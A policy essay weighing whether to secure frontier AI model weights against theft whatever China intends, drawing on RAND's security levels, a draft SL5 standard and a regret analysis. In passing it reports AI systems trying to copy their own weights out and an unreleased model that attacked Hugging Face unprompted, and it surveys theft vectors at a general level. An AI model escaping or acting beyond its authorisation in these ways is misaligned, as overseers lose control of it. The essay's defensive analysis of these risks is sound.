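# Protecting frontier AI model weights when China's intentions are uncertain

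## What model weights are, how their protection is graded, and what China might intend

A trained AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a very large collection of numbers called weights. During training, the developer runs huge quantities of text and other data through the model and adjusts the weights step by step to improve its outputs. Anyone who has the finished file and suitable computers can run the model. The American companies with the most capable systems ("frontier models"), including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, keep the weights of their best models on machines they control and sell access over the internet. Much of the American debate about protecting weights concerns theft by China. But China might turn out to be a sincere partner in keeping AI safe while still competing for markets and power, and the United States has to decide how much protection to pay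 for before it knows China's intentions. The question is whether protection would be worth having even if China were sincere.

### Why a copied file matters

In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) said the file for a leading model is several terabytes, which makes it hard but possible to steal. (Helen Toner is the interim head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023.) She said that a thief who gets the file has the model's capabilities without the team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it.

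Running a model costs very little compared with training one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the report from the US research organisation RAND that supplied most of the vocabulary in this debate, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of using such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is roughly three-quarters of a word). At that price, GPT-4's reported training cost would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. These prices are from 2024, but Toner's range for training costs in 2026 is of the same order.

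The thief still needs computing power and the model's architecture, which is the layout of the network that the weights fit into. A shortage of computing power mainly limits how many people can use the model, since even a modest number of chips can run it. RAND considered the architecture a weak obstacle because it is a small piece of information that many employees have to know, and a thief might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

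Theft also removes the developer's control over how the model is used. When customers reach a model through a company's interface, the company can filter their questions and the model's answers, watch for misuse and close accounts. It can do none of this once a thief has the weights. The stolen model keeps its trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests, because that is stored in the weights, but further training can remove it. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, has said that when developers deliberately publish a model's weights, other people and firms can customise them beyond the developer's control. A thief can do the same with stolen weights.

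A company can change a stolen password, but it cannot disable a stolen copy of its model weights or know how many further copies exist. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day leaked irreversibly, citing Meta's language model in 2023 and a model from the French firm Mistral in January 2024. Both ended up on the open internet. A government that stole weights would presumably guard its copy, so the harm would spread less, but the victim might take years to find out. Several national security experts told RAND that most of the state attacks they knew of had never become public. A stolen copy does lose value as newer models overtake it.

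### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

RAND's team interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and compiled 38 "attack vectors", or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. Many are mundane, such as exploiting outdated software, a stolen password or a misconfigured server. Others are espionage techniques, such as bribing or blackmailing an employee, placing a candidate in a job, tampering with a supplier's equipment, or reading the faint electromagnetic signals from computers. The list also includes armed break-ins. Some of the tools are cheap, including a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. Defences against one category do not protect against the others, and securing one server does not protect the weights if a second copy is stored somewhere less secure.

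The experts then scored how feasible each vector was for five classes of attacker, which RAND calls operational capacities (OC1 to OC5). Eight of the 38 vectors looked infeasible for the bottom three classes but feasible for states. RAND defines each security level, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attacker it should stop. RAND's follow-up study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprints the definitions unchanged. The table condenses them and includes a few of the measures RAND associates with each level.

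| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of one operation | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic hackers (OC2) | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders (OC3) | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one employee with access | Few people with access, software interfaces that resist copying, insider-threat programme |
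| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable states (OC4) | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | 1,000 specialists ahead of public knowledge, years, up to $1 billion | Network with no outside connection, protection on a par with top-secret material |

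The levels are cumulative, and the requirements rise faster towards the top. RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The attacker's budget is a hundred times larger at SL5 than at SL4. The claims of protection also weaken, from an SL1 system that "can likely thwart" its attackers to an SL5 system that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them.

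China appears in several rows of this table. A Chinese company that pays an engineer to copy files falls under OC3. Routine operations by China's intelligence services fall under OC4, and RAND estimated that the top cyber nations can each run more than 100 of these a year. OC5 covers only operations against the few targets a state wants most. "Secure against China" therefore has no single meaning, since a company at SL3 might stop the engineer but not the intelligence services.

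It is less clear how far to trust the upper rows. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but their views on SL4 and SL5 ranged from thinking the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker to thinking no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people could have access to the weights. Some insisted on the low tens, while others said such a tight limit was unnecessary or unworkable. RAND offers its lists of measures for calibration, not as a standard for companies to comply with. In 2024 it judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and that nobody could protect an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers. Developing what was missing might take about five years.

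### What the 2026 standard for SL5 adds

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, treats the top level, SL5, as an engineering problem. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out the first draft of its standard, version 0.1. The standard aims to put AI companies in a position, by 2028 or 2029, to adopt SL5 within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore covers only things that take years to arrange: buildings, chips, suppliers and a system for vetting staff. Its requirements are written as additions to a US government catalogue of security controls (NIST SP 800-53), so a company that follows the catalogue can see what it would have to do differently.

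The design centres on a network with no connection to the outside world. It contains "weight enclaves", each confined to one building, where only tested and cryptographically signed code may run. Only people with the highest grade of the company's own vetting may enter the secure areas unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. The last line of defence is a physical limit on bandwidth at each enclave's boundary. Copying out a three-terabyte file would take under seven hours at one gigabit per second, but about nine months at one megabit per second, which would give the defenders a long time to notice. The limit also hampers legitimate work because large transfers between enclaves have to go by encrypted disk, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that training one model across several sites may prove infeasible.

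The draft also changes the main purpose of SL5. RAND's difficulty in 2024 was protecting a model that serves customers online. Thiergart and colleagues consider a company close to fully automating its own AI research, whose best model earns more by doing that research in-house than by serving the public. Such a model can run on an isolated network. The design supports development, training and internal use, so it avoids RAND's difficulty without solving it. The draft also names a threat unrelated to any foreign government, an AI system that tries to copy itself to outside systems, but this version contains no measures aimed specifically at that threat.

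It is still a plan. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether private vetting can ever be good enough without government help. They also do not think current AI chips meet the requirements. On Nvidia's Blackwell generation, for example, protecting a model in memory still depends on the host computer's processor, and commercial designs do not account for physical attacks.

The draft also lists assets other than weights that a company may want to protect, and any estimate of what security achieves has to distinguish between them. Stolen weights give a thief a working model at once. Algorithmic insights are the unpublished know-how for building the next model, held in code, documents and people's heads, and they can leak in a conversation. A competitor can gather a model's outputs through an ordinary customer account and use them as training material, which is called distillation. A bandwidth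 limit can stop someone from copying out several terabytes of weights, but not from passing on an insight that fits in a sentence. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a company could reasonably hold its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2.

### Three cases of Chinese intent

China might be a *hostile racer*, whose leaders want the strongest AI for advantage over the United States, would steal weights whenever they could, and would treat any safety agreement as cover. It might be a *rival that also wants to limit catastrophic risk*. This China would compete just as hard and steal weights when it expected to benefit, but it would fear some of the same disasters as the United States, such as an AI system that escapes human control or helps a terrorist make a pathogen. It would keep an agreement as long as it could see that the other side was keeping it too. Or China might be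 a *sincere partner* on AI safety, whose leaders would keep an agreement even where they could cheat undetected. A sincere partner could still be a commercial and military competitor, because the partnership would cover only preventing AI from causing a catastrophe.

The evidence leaves all three open. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, reminded a congressional commission of the Titan Rain attacks on the US government and its defence contractors more than twenty years ago, and of Operation Aurora, which took intellectual property from American technology companies in 2009. He said he hears less today of the optimism that met the 2015 understanding between Presidents Obama and Xi on commercial cyberespionage. That record fits a hostile racer. Yet Lohn, a colleague of Toner's at Georgetown, also calls China's incentives to steal American AI "mixed". In his account, China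 is running a different race, for reach, with free models that are good enough for most purposes. He adds that it blocks American AI services at home, and that by April 2026 it had bought none of the AI chips that Washington had recently cleared for sale. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI. The official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are almost identical, and both promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected the two sides to share methods of testing models before release, though he warned against illusions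 about their differences. Promises to talk and to warn commit neither side to much, so a hostile racer could make them as easily as a partner.

"China" is also shorthand for several bodies that may want different things. The leadership may be sincere about the agreements it signs while an intelligence service keeps spying, and companies may steal for their own profit. Toner listed as open questions whether Chinese AI companies coordinate their harvesting of American models' outputs and whether their government helps. In January 2026 Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who had worked at Google, became the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the US Economic Espionage Act. He had taken confidential files, many of them about Google's AI chips, but one engineer's conviction is little evidence of what Xi Jinping wants from AI safety.

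Even a sincere partner may have reasons to spy. Lohn pointed out that outsiders could not try Anthropic's Mythos model, so China would have to steal it to learn what it could do. He offered this as a motive for a competitor, but a government frightened of what American laboratories were building would have the same motive, perhaps more strongly. Once an agreement existed, its spies would also want to check that the Americans were keeping it. Chinese hackers might therefore still try to steal the weights even if China is sincere about AI safety. The expected damage from a theft would be lower, though, as long as the copy stayed in the government's hands, because a sincere government would be less inclined to use the model recklessly.

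### No-regret and low-regret measures

If nobody can say which case holds, it helps to look for measures that do well in all of them. Let *B*(*i*) and *C*(*i*) be a measure's benefit and cost under a given Chinese intent *i*. A *no-regret* measure is one for which *B*(*i*) > *C*(*i*) under every plausible intent. A *low-regret* measure may lose under some intent, but its worst net loss, the largest value of *C*(*i*) − *B*(*i*), is small. Neither test needs a probability for any of the three cases, which is useful because American experts disagree about those probabilities. The second test does need a judgement about what counts as small. Cost, like benefit, can depend on intent. For example, if tight security made cooperation harder, the loss would be greatest when China was a sincere partner and there was real cooperation to lose.

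Whether protecting weights is worth the cost regardless of China's intentions may well depend on the security level. The lower levels stop criminals and disgruntled employees, who exist whatever Beijing wants, and they consist largely of ordinary good practice. SL5 is far more expensive and adds protection against the few operations that a top state most wants to succeed. Each step up therefore has to be judged separately. Suppose, with invented figures, that reaching SL3 costs 10 and is worth 30 even if China is a sincere partner, while going on to SL5 costs another 60 and is worth another 45. The whole package comes out 5 ahead, so it looks like a no-regret measure, but a government that judged only the package would miss the loss of 15 on the second step. Whether that step still counts as low-regret depends on how the loss compares with what the step would save if China were a hostile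 racer.

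## Two arguments for security: one that needs a hostile China and one that does not

Most American writers who want AI companies to guard their weights more tightly argue from the race with China. They say the United States is ahead by months and a stolen file would erase the lead at once, so the companies must secure their best models. This argument is much weaker if China turns out to be a sincere partner on AI safety. A second argument, based on the threat from other thieves and the value of keeping options open, would hold whatever Beijing wanted. Many writers make both arguments in the same piece, so it takes some work to see how much of their case depends on a hostile China.

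### The race argument

The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* states this argument plainly. Covino and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, wrote it in 2025, before the White House published its AI Action Plan that July. They cited experts who put Chinese AI seven to ten months behind American AI. They worry about "internal models", which a company is still testing or keeps for its own use. *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, by Acharya and Delaney, argues that companies use their most powerful systems internally for months before releasing them. Anyone who stole those systems would get something better than any customer can buy. Chinese hackers might even know more about them than American national security officials do.

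Covino and Delaney expect China to use a stolen model in several ways. The Chinese military already uses American models that anyone can download, so it would probably use a stolen one too, and a model good at hacking could help it attack American infrastructure. A model built to automate AI research could help Chinese developers build their next generation of models. Chinese companies could also distil the stolen model into smaller, cheaper ones. This would let the companies undercut American competitors on price and reduce their need for the advanced chips that US export controls are meant to keep from them.

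As evidence that China has the means, Covino and Delaney cite a 150% rise in China-related hacking in 2024, reported by the security company CrowdStrike, and break-ins at Microsoft, the State Department and American telecommunications companies. None of these was a theft of model weights, but they suggest that a company with ordinary commercial defences would struggle to keep Chinese intelligence out.

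The best-known version of the argument is an older one, from *Situational Awareness*, an essay series that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in 2024. He thought that stealing GPT-4 would do China little good, but he feared the theft of a later model that could do AI research by itself. Many copies of such a model, working together, might build a better one, which would build a better one still, and AI might quickly go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A country that stole the weights at the start of this "intelligence explosion" could run the same process, even if it had been far behind. The two countries would then be nearly level during the most dangerous period. Aschenbrenner thought the United States would have a reasonable margin to make its systems safe if it led by one or two years, but none if it led by only one or two months.

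He also answered the objection that tight security slows research. If it slowed American laboratories by 10%, he replied, the country would keep 90% of its progress as an advantage over China, whereas it would keep nothing if everything were stolen. This comparison overstates the benefit of security because it assumes that theft is certain without security and impossible with it. A simple alternative is to multiply research speed by the chance of avoiding theft. With invented chances of theft, if security cuts the chance from 30% to 10%, the country keeps 0.9 × 0.9, or 81% of the full advantage, compared with 70% without the security. If security cuts the chance only from 10% to 5%, the country keeps 85.5%, compared with 90% without it, so the slowdown isn't worthwhile. Even this calculation overstates the benefit a little, since a lead is the difference between two countries' progress and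 a 10% slowdown can reduce it by more than 10%.

Aschenbrenner reported that, according to a security specialist, China could probably still steal the weights even after a crash security programme by the companies, if it made the theft its top priority. Reducing the chance below 10% would more or less require a government project. He also expected American laboratories to be years ahead by default if they could keep their research secret. In August 2026 the lead was about eight months, according to Fist, Khan and colleagues in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. Aschenbrenner could answer that the secrets leaked, as he had warned they would. Either way, a theft in 2026 could have erased a lead of only months.

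People who make the race argument see a short lead as a reason for more urgency. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, saying that the United States is only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) feared that China might reach human-level AI first, perhaps through espionage, and gain a monopoly on global power. He proposed leaving low-risk models alone and treating the riskiest as state secrets, with government-audited data centres and federal vetting of staff.

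Two Republican senators, Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks, also made this argument in an April 2026 letter to nine AI companies, which Banks's office printed in *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026). They treated China's hostility as settled, writing that China "will do whatever it takes to overtake U.S. AI leadership" and that stealing weights would be more like stealing a finished product than a blueprint. They asked each company whether it could protect its weights from Chinese attackers and, if not, what it would need to do so. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* stressed the senators' interest in insiders, including how many Chinese nationals had access. However, one of their nine questions has little to do with China. They asked whom a company would tell if one of its own AI models tried to copy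 weights out.

In presidential memoranda of June 2026, the administration also directed national security agencies to partner with willing companies to protect advanced AI from foreign theft, according to the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump.

The most alarming part of this argument depends on a hostile China. In Aschenbrenner's scenario, the United States and China hurry through an intelligence explosion because neither trusts the other to slow down. If China were sincere about safety, it would keep an agreement to go slowly, and that agreement, rather than the American lead, would provide the margin for caution. The commercial part would still hold, because a sincere partner on safety could sell a distilled copy of a stolen model at half the price. Some of the military part would hold too. But lost sales are a much weaker reason to bear the cost of SL5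 than a lost race to superintelligence.

### An argument that does not depend on Beijing

Several of the same authors say China is not the only possible thief. *Situational Awareness* also names Russia, Iran, North Korea and terrorists. Arnold says Russia's intelligence services could steal secrets too. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* notes that China and Russia have both declared AI critical to their competitiveness. In 2024 RAND cited both intellectual property protection and national security as motives for securing weights, and it also discussed the misuse of AI in hacking and biology. Criminals might also steal a model to sell it, and employees might steal one because of a grudge.

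How much these thieves add to the case for *more* security depends on what the companies have already done. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the defences of frontier AI companies at roughly SL3, the level that RAND designed against crime syndicates and insiders. If that is right, the companies already have much of the protection that the argument from criminals can justify. The case for moving to SL4 or SL5 would then rest mainly on the threat from other states, and from criminals who become more dangerous than they were when RAND drew up the scale. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, one of the scale's creators, expects AI models to make poorly resourced attackers more capable. If he is right, a company that stays at SL3 will gradually lose its protection against ordinary criminals.

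A China that sincerely wanted to cooperate would have its own reasons to want American weights kept from these other thieves. If a terrorist group used a stolen American model to help make a pathogen, the epidemic could spread to China. The United States would have the same interest in keeping Chinese weights secure. The two countries would also have trouble keeping a dangerous kind of model under joint control while a third party was running a copy. The argument that does not depend on China's intentions is therefore stronger than a list of lesser thieves suggests, because theft by one of them could undermine the cooperation that made China less of a worry. The argument is weaker if the third party could download a comparable published model.

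Security also keeps choices open. A company that has kept its weights safe can continue to keep them to itself, share them later with a Chinese partner, or let inspectors examine them under an agreement. If the weights are stolen, the company permanently loses the choice to keep them to itself. Someone who does not know which choice will look right in two years should therefore prefer security, other things being equal. Nevo says his programme would give the government and industry "optionality". In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue more generally that governments that think AI could transform society should keep as many options open as they can before that happens.

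This strand of the argument has two limits. The option to share is valuable only if somebody might use it, so it offers nothing to an official who is certain that the United States will never share anything with China. Building the option also takes years where it involves buildings, chips and vetting, so a government that waits for clear evidence of Chinese intent may start too late. This lead time is a good reason to start the slow items early, but not to impose every restriction now, since a company can put many of the faster ones in place later.

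Strong containment would be useful even if nobody were trying to steal the weights. Fist and colleagues suggest testing new models inside a secure cluster, where a model would have less chance of escaping. Their example is the unreleased OpenAI model that, without being told to, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A secure cluster helps with this problem equally whether China is a partner or an enemy. Only some security measures address both theft and escape, though. Limiting outgoing data helps against both a spy and a runaway model, while vetting employees does nothing about the model.

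Representative Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, has used both arguments. At the committee's April hearing on what it called China's campaign to steal America's AI edge, he pressed witnesses about distillation (House Select Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses During Hearing*, 2026). In late September 2026 he wrote to five AI companies about the security of their models, and his letters name both a non-state thief and China. It is harder for a company to dismiss a question about non-state thieves by saying that relations with Beijing are improving. Khanna wrote as a member of the minority, who can ask for answers but cannot compel them. That may change. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the midterm elections gave Democrats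 majorities in both chambers and that the party looks eager to investigate technology companies.

### A list of "low-regret" measures that includes weight security

In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, published 23 policy measures that it called low-regret. The occasion was an open letter in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to prepare for "pacing", or deliberately limiting the speed of, AI research done by AI. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, were unsure whether pacing would prove necessary. They therefore looked for measures that would be worth taking even if it did not, and required each to meet five criteria:

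1. It should target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
2. It should slow the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible, and ideally speed it up.
3. It should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely.
4. It should not systematically put more cautious laboratories and countries at a disadvantage.
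5. It should not create a regulatory apparatus that somebody is likely to misuse, for instance to concentrate power in a few companies.

Weight security is number 19. Fist and colleagues want defence and intelligence agencies, the government's AI testing centre and research bodies such as RAND to agree on guidelines for protecting weights, particularly at SL4 and SL5. They also want the government to build a prototype cluster at one of those levels, where a company could move a very sensitive model if it had to. They cite RAND estimates of $37–50 million for a proof of concept and $277–345 million for a version large enough for an enterprise.

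The list was not meant to show that weight security is worthwhile whatever China intends. The uncertainty in its third criterion is about automated AI research, and none of the five criteria covers how a measure would perform if China were sincere. Fist and colleagues put number 19 under "Extend the US AI lead", and under "Competition with China" in their shorter version. Their main reason for it is also the one used in the race argument. Other measures would lengthen the American lead, perhaps to more than two years, and protecting the weights would stop China from quickly erasing it.

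On that reasoning, weight security becomes more valuable as the other measures succeed. If each month of lead is worth the same, a theft that wipes out 24 months does three times the damage of one that wipes out eight. A government that tightens its chip controls but leaves the weights exposed would raise the reward for stealing them. But this reasoning depends on the race argument, since the length of the lead over China matters much less if China is a sincere partner or the thief is a criminal gang.

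Other parts of the list lean the opposite way. Fist and colleagues say that a longer lead would give Washington more leverage in negotiations as well as more time. They also argue that because somebody could always steal the leading model's weights, even a two-year lead would be fragile, and the United States should therefore prepare to work with China on risks that both will face. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026) that the recommendations would give countries, especially the United States, more options. Clark is not a disinterested party, since Anthropic would benefit if the government paid for part of its security.

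Number 19 is probably also low-regret whatever China intends, though the reasons for this appear mostly in passing. A prototype at a few hundred million dollars is cheap for a government, and it would be useful against Russia and for testing models that might escape, even if China gave no cause for concern. The case for a prototype does not settle whether every frontier company should *operate* at SL4 or SL5, which would cost far more and affect daily work. Guidelines alone may also conflict with the fourth criterion, because a careful company that followed expensive voluntary guidelines would fall behind a careless one that ignored them. Aschenbrenner described the same problem in 2024 when he called security a tragedy of the commons, in which a slowdown that hurts one company alone would be acceptable if all of them bore it.

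### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, and serve only to show how the two arguments combine. Suppose a package of extra security costs $1 billion a year, counting both money and lost research time. It cuts the yearly chance that somebody other than China steals the weights from 3% to 1%. If China poses no threat at all, the package breaks even when

(0.03 − 0.01) × *L* = $1 billion,

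where *L* is the average loss from one such theft. So *L* has to be at least $50 billion.

The $50 billion threshold is far above the cost of training a leading model. The victim of a theft still has its own copy, so the loss would have to come mostly from what the thief did with the model. The figure could be an average over very unequal outcomes. If 99 thefts in 100 did no harm and the hundredth contributed to a disaster costing $5 trillion, the average loss would be $50 billion. Someone who thinks a stolen model might help cause a pandemic can reach the threshold quite easily, but anyone who expects thieves to use it for fraud or to resell cheap access would estimate a much smaller loss.

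Now suppose that China is hostile, that the same package cuts its yearly chance of success from 10% to 5%, and that a Chinese theft would cost the United States $100 billion. For comparison, Covino and Delaney cite an FBI estimate that all Chinese intellectual property theft and corporate espionage against American companies costs nearly $600 billion a year. The package would save an expected $5 billion a year, five times its cost, even if nobody else ever tried to steal anything. With China as the only thief, the package would break even if a theft cost $20 billion.

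In an intermediate case, China is a sincere partner that still spies but uses its copy of the weights carefully. If the yearly chance of theft is again 10% without the package and 5% with it, and the loss is only $5 billion, the package prevents an expected loss of $0.25 billion a year from this spying. The table gives the package's yearly net benefit under each kind of China, for three values of the loss from a theft by others.

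| Loss per theft by others | No threat from China | Partner that still spies | Hostile China |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | −$0.6 billion | −$0.35 billion | +$4.4 billion |
| $50 billion | $0 | +$0.25 billion | +$5.0 billion |
| $80 billion | +$0.6 billion | +$0.85 billion | +$5.6 billion |

The package is no-regret only in the bottom row. In the top row it may still be low-regret, because its worst result is a loss of $0.6 billion a year, which is small beside the $4.4 billion it gains if China is hostile. If a government was willing to use probabilities and considered only the "no threat" and "hostile" cases, it would favour the package in the top row if it put the chance of a hostile China above 12%.

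So far the example leaves out what security does to cooperation with China. Let *K* be that effect in billions of dollars a year, positive if secure weights make an agreement easier to reach or to keep, and negative if tight security makes China less willing to cooperate. The net benefit of the package is then

(0.02 × *L*) + (0.05 × *L*<sub>China</sub>) + *K* − 1,

where *L* and *L*<sub>China</sub> are the losses, also in billions, from a theft by others and by China. With no Chinese threat, the break-even value of *L* becomes 50 × (1 − *K*). If the package improves cooperation by half a billion dollars a year, a loss of $25 billion per theft is enough to justify it. If it harms cooperation by the same amount, the threshold rises to $75 billion.

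If China is hostile, there is little real cooperation to gain or lose, so *K* is close to zero. *K* can be large only if China is at least partly sincere, which is also when the rest of the case for security is weakest. A modest harm to cooperation could therefore make a no-regret measure fail the test. In the table's top row, a *K* of −0.5 when China poses no threat would increase the loss to $1.1 billion and raise the break-even chance of a hostile China from 12% to 20%. The race argument would still hold for anyone who thought hostility likely, but it would no longer be true that China's intent hardly mattered.

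The formula assumes that a single decision-maker bears both the costs and the losses, but the company pays for the security while others would suffer much of the damage from a theft. A security package that is well worth $1 billion to the country may therefore be a bad investment for the company. This is true whatever China's intentions are, and it is the best argument for some public funding or common rules.

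People in this debate disagree about the values of terms in the formula. Those who argue from the race put *L*<sub>China</sub> very high, because they think a few months of lead could decide who controls the most powerful technology in history. Those who expect China to get similar capabilities soon through distillation or independent work will put it lower, and will also lower *L* if third parties can download something nearly as good. People who think the companies already stop most criminals and insiders will doubt that more security can cut the chance of theft by others from 3% to 1%. Researchers who worry about slower work and lost foreign colleagues think the cost is well above the salaries and hardware. People disagree even about the sign of *K*. Some expect Beijing to see locked-down laboratories as preparation for a race, and others doubt that either government would sign an agreement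 about models that a third party could steal.

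## The view that locking down the labs can do harm

Besides the cost of guards and hardware, security has side effects. A locked-down company can hide more from its own government and has more control over who uses its models. A rival government may mistake these protections for preparations to dominate it, and may race harder or attack. Some of these effects would do the most damage if China were sincere, so they matter a good deal to whether security is worth having regardless of China's intentions.

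### Secrecy at home

A company that gets used to keeping secrets from China may also keep them from Congress. Toner raised this danger in the same Senate testimony where she called weights the most important thing to protect. Private companies build the most capable AI, and neither Congress nor the executive branch can see much of what they do. The companies' choices about what to release, and when, determine what outsiders learn about the speed of progress. Covino and Delaney fear that Chinese hackers know more about unreleased models than American officials do. If so, shutting out the hackers and changing nothing else would leave almost nobody outside the companies who knew about those models. Toner warned that concerns about intellectual property must not become an excuse for withholding information about risks, though she gave no example of a company using them that way.

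Her answer was that little of the information worth disclosing would help a competitor. She listed five kinds:

- results of tests of what models can do and what risks they pose
- the goals and rules that a company trains its models to follow
- the company's reasons for thinking its precautions are sufficient, sometimes called a safety case
- how much the company uses AI internally, and how far it has automated its own research
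- reports from whistleblowers

Someone who wanted to copy a model would look for other things, such as the weights, the architecture, the training recipe and the full datasets. Toner would let companies keep those secret.

She also described three ways to disclose. A company can publish, which informs the most people but also lets rivals read the material. It can give the government alone the results that bear on national security, such as tests of whether a model helps with cyberattacks or bioweapons. Or it can let an independent auditor inspect sensitive material on site under a non-disclosure agreement. Such an audit could work even on a network with no outside connection, though the auditor would need the same vetting or escort as anyone else.

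Security specialists also want more disclosure. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders in industry, government and civil society which kinds of AI security work mattered most. Trusted systems for sharing threat intelligence and incident reports ranked second, and protocols for auditing AI companies ranked seventh. Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells such audits, and they acknowledge that the recommendations could expand its market.

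Two items on Toner's list are riskier to publish than the rest. A full safety case might reveal weaknesses in a company's defences, so she suggested publishing a high-level version without the sensitive details. Beijing would learn from figures on automated research how close an American company was to an intelligence explosion, so it would be safer to give them to the US government than to publish them.

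Another of Toner's arguments for disclosure was that companies already store sensitive information on systems that spies can break into. Giving the government a copy therefore adds less risk than it seems to, especially if the government keeps it on a classified network. This argument gets weaker as company security improves. Once a company reached SL5, a copy in a less secure government office could be the easiest one to steal.

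Whistleblowing is harder to reconcile with tight security because staff vetting and access limits reduce the number of people who know enough to complain. Toner said existing laws mostly protect employees who report illegal acts, while much of what worries people about AI is legal. She supported a bill to protect AI whistleblowers introduced by Senator Grassley, who was also one of the two senators asking companies about Chinese theft. Few of the secrets a whistleblower might reveal are weights, though. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the former OpenAI policy lead Miles Brundage calls model weights specifically "a good target" for protection. A security programme aimed only at the weights gives a company little excuse for hiding anything else. The company could restrict access to the weights to a few dozen people and still let hundreds see the test results.

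### Power in few hands

Some people worry more about a few companies controlling AI than about thieves stealing model weights. Andy Konwinski (2026), a co-founder of the software company Databricks, grants in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that many leaders of frontier companies are thoughtful and face difficult problems, but adds that "good intentions are not a governance system". He thinks democracy and open science both draw their legitimacy from wide participation, and says AI is moving away from such participation because of the incentives of a few organisations, though nobody planned this. The blogger pgasawa argues in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* that if only a few laboratories may build frontier models, they become single points of failure for the many products that depend on them and get to decide who may use AI and on what terms.

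Neither essay is mainly about theft, but tighter security could make the problem they describe worse. If the law required SL5 of every frontier developer, a small company might be unable to afford it. A company that needed the government's help to vet its staff would give the government a say in who worked there. Over time, control could move from a few companies to one government.

Most of this is an objection to closed models rather than to secure ones. A company can guard its weights well for a year and then publish them, or keep them closed and guard them badly. Weak security is also a poor way to spread power. A Chinese intelligence service that stole a model would probably keep it to itself, so a foreign government would share control with the company and the public would be no better off. Only a leak onto the open internet, like that of Meta's model in 2023, gives everyone a copy,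 and Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* points out that nobody can enforce safeguards after that.

It is also unclear how much having several developers spreads power. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, predicts great economic inequality on the current path even with many developers. Someone who wanted to seize power could still use methods such as extortion. The agenda, which supports an international halt to dangerous AI development, also warns that central control of computing power carries a major risk of authoritarian rule. It concludes that the net effect of having many projects is uncertain.

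Weak security also helps people inside a company who want power for themselves. An employee might copy a model and run it where nobody is watching, or secretly retrain it to favour one person's interests. The two-person and signed-code rules in the draft SL5 standard would make both harder, but they do much less to restrain whoever sets the rules. A chief executive who can approve the code and choose both people could tamper with the model even if it were well defended against everyone else. Anyone worried about concentrated power should therefore want both strong security and an outside auditor to check how the company's leaders use their access.

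### How a sealed programme looks to a rival

Political scientists speak of a "security dilemma" when one country's defences make another feel less safe and the other arms itself in response. Tighter security at AI labs could create one. If an American company disconnected its network and stopped releasing its best models, Chinese officials would struggle to tell whether it was only protecting its property or whether the United States was about to build something overwhelming.

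*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, sets out a theory called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. A state with sole control of an AI far more capable than humans might develop new weapons so quickly that its rivals could no longer defend themselves, even with nuclear weapons. If the state lost control of the AI, its rivals would be in danger too. Both dangers would give them a strong reason to sabotage the project before it succeeded. They could spoil training runs with cyberattacks, interfere with power or chip supplies, or in the extreme case bomb data centres. A government that expects this has less to gain from racing ahead, so it may hold back or negotiate.

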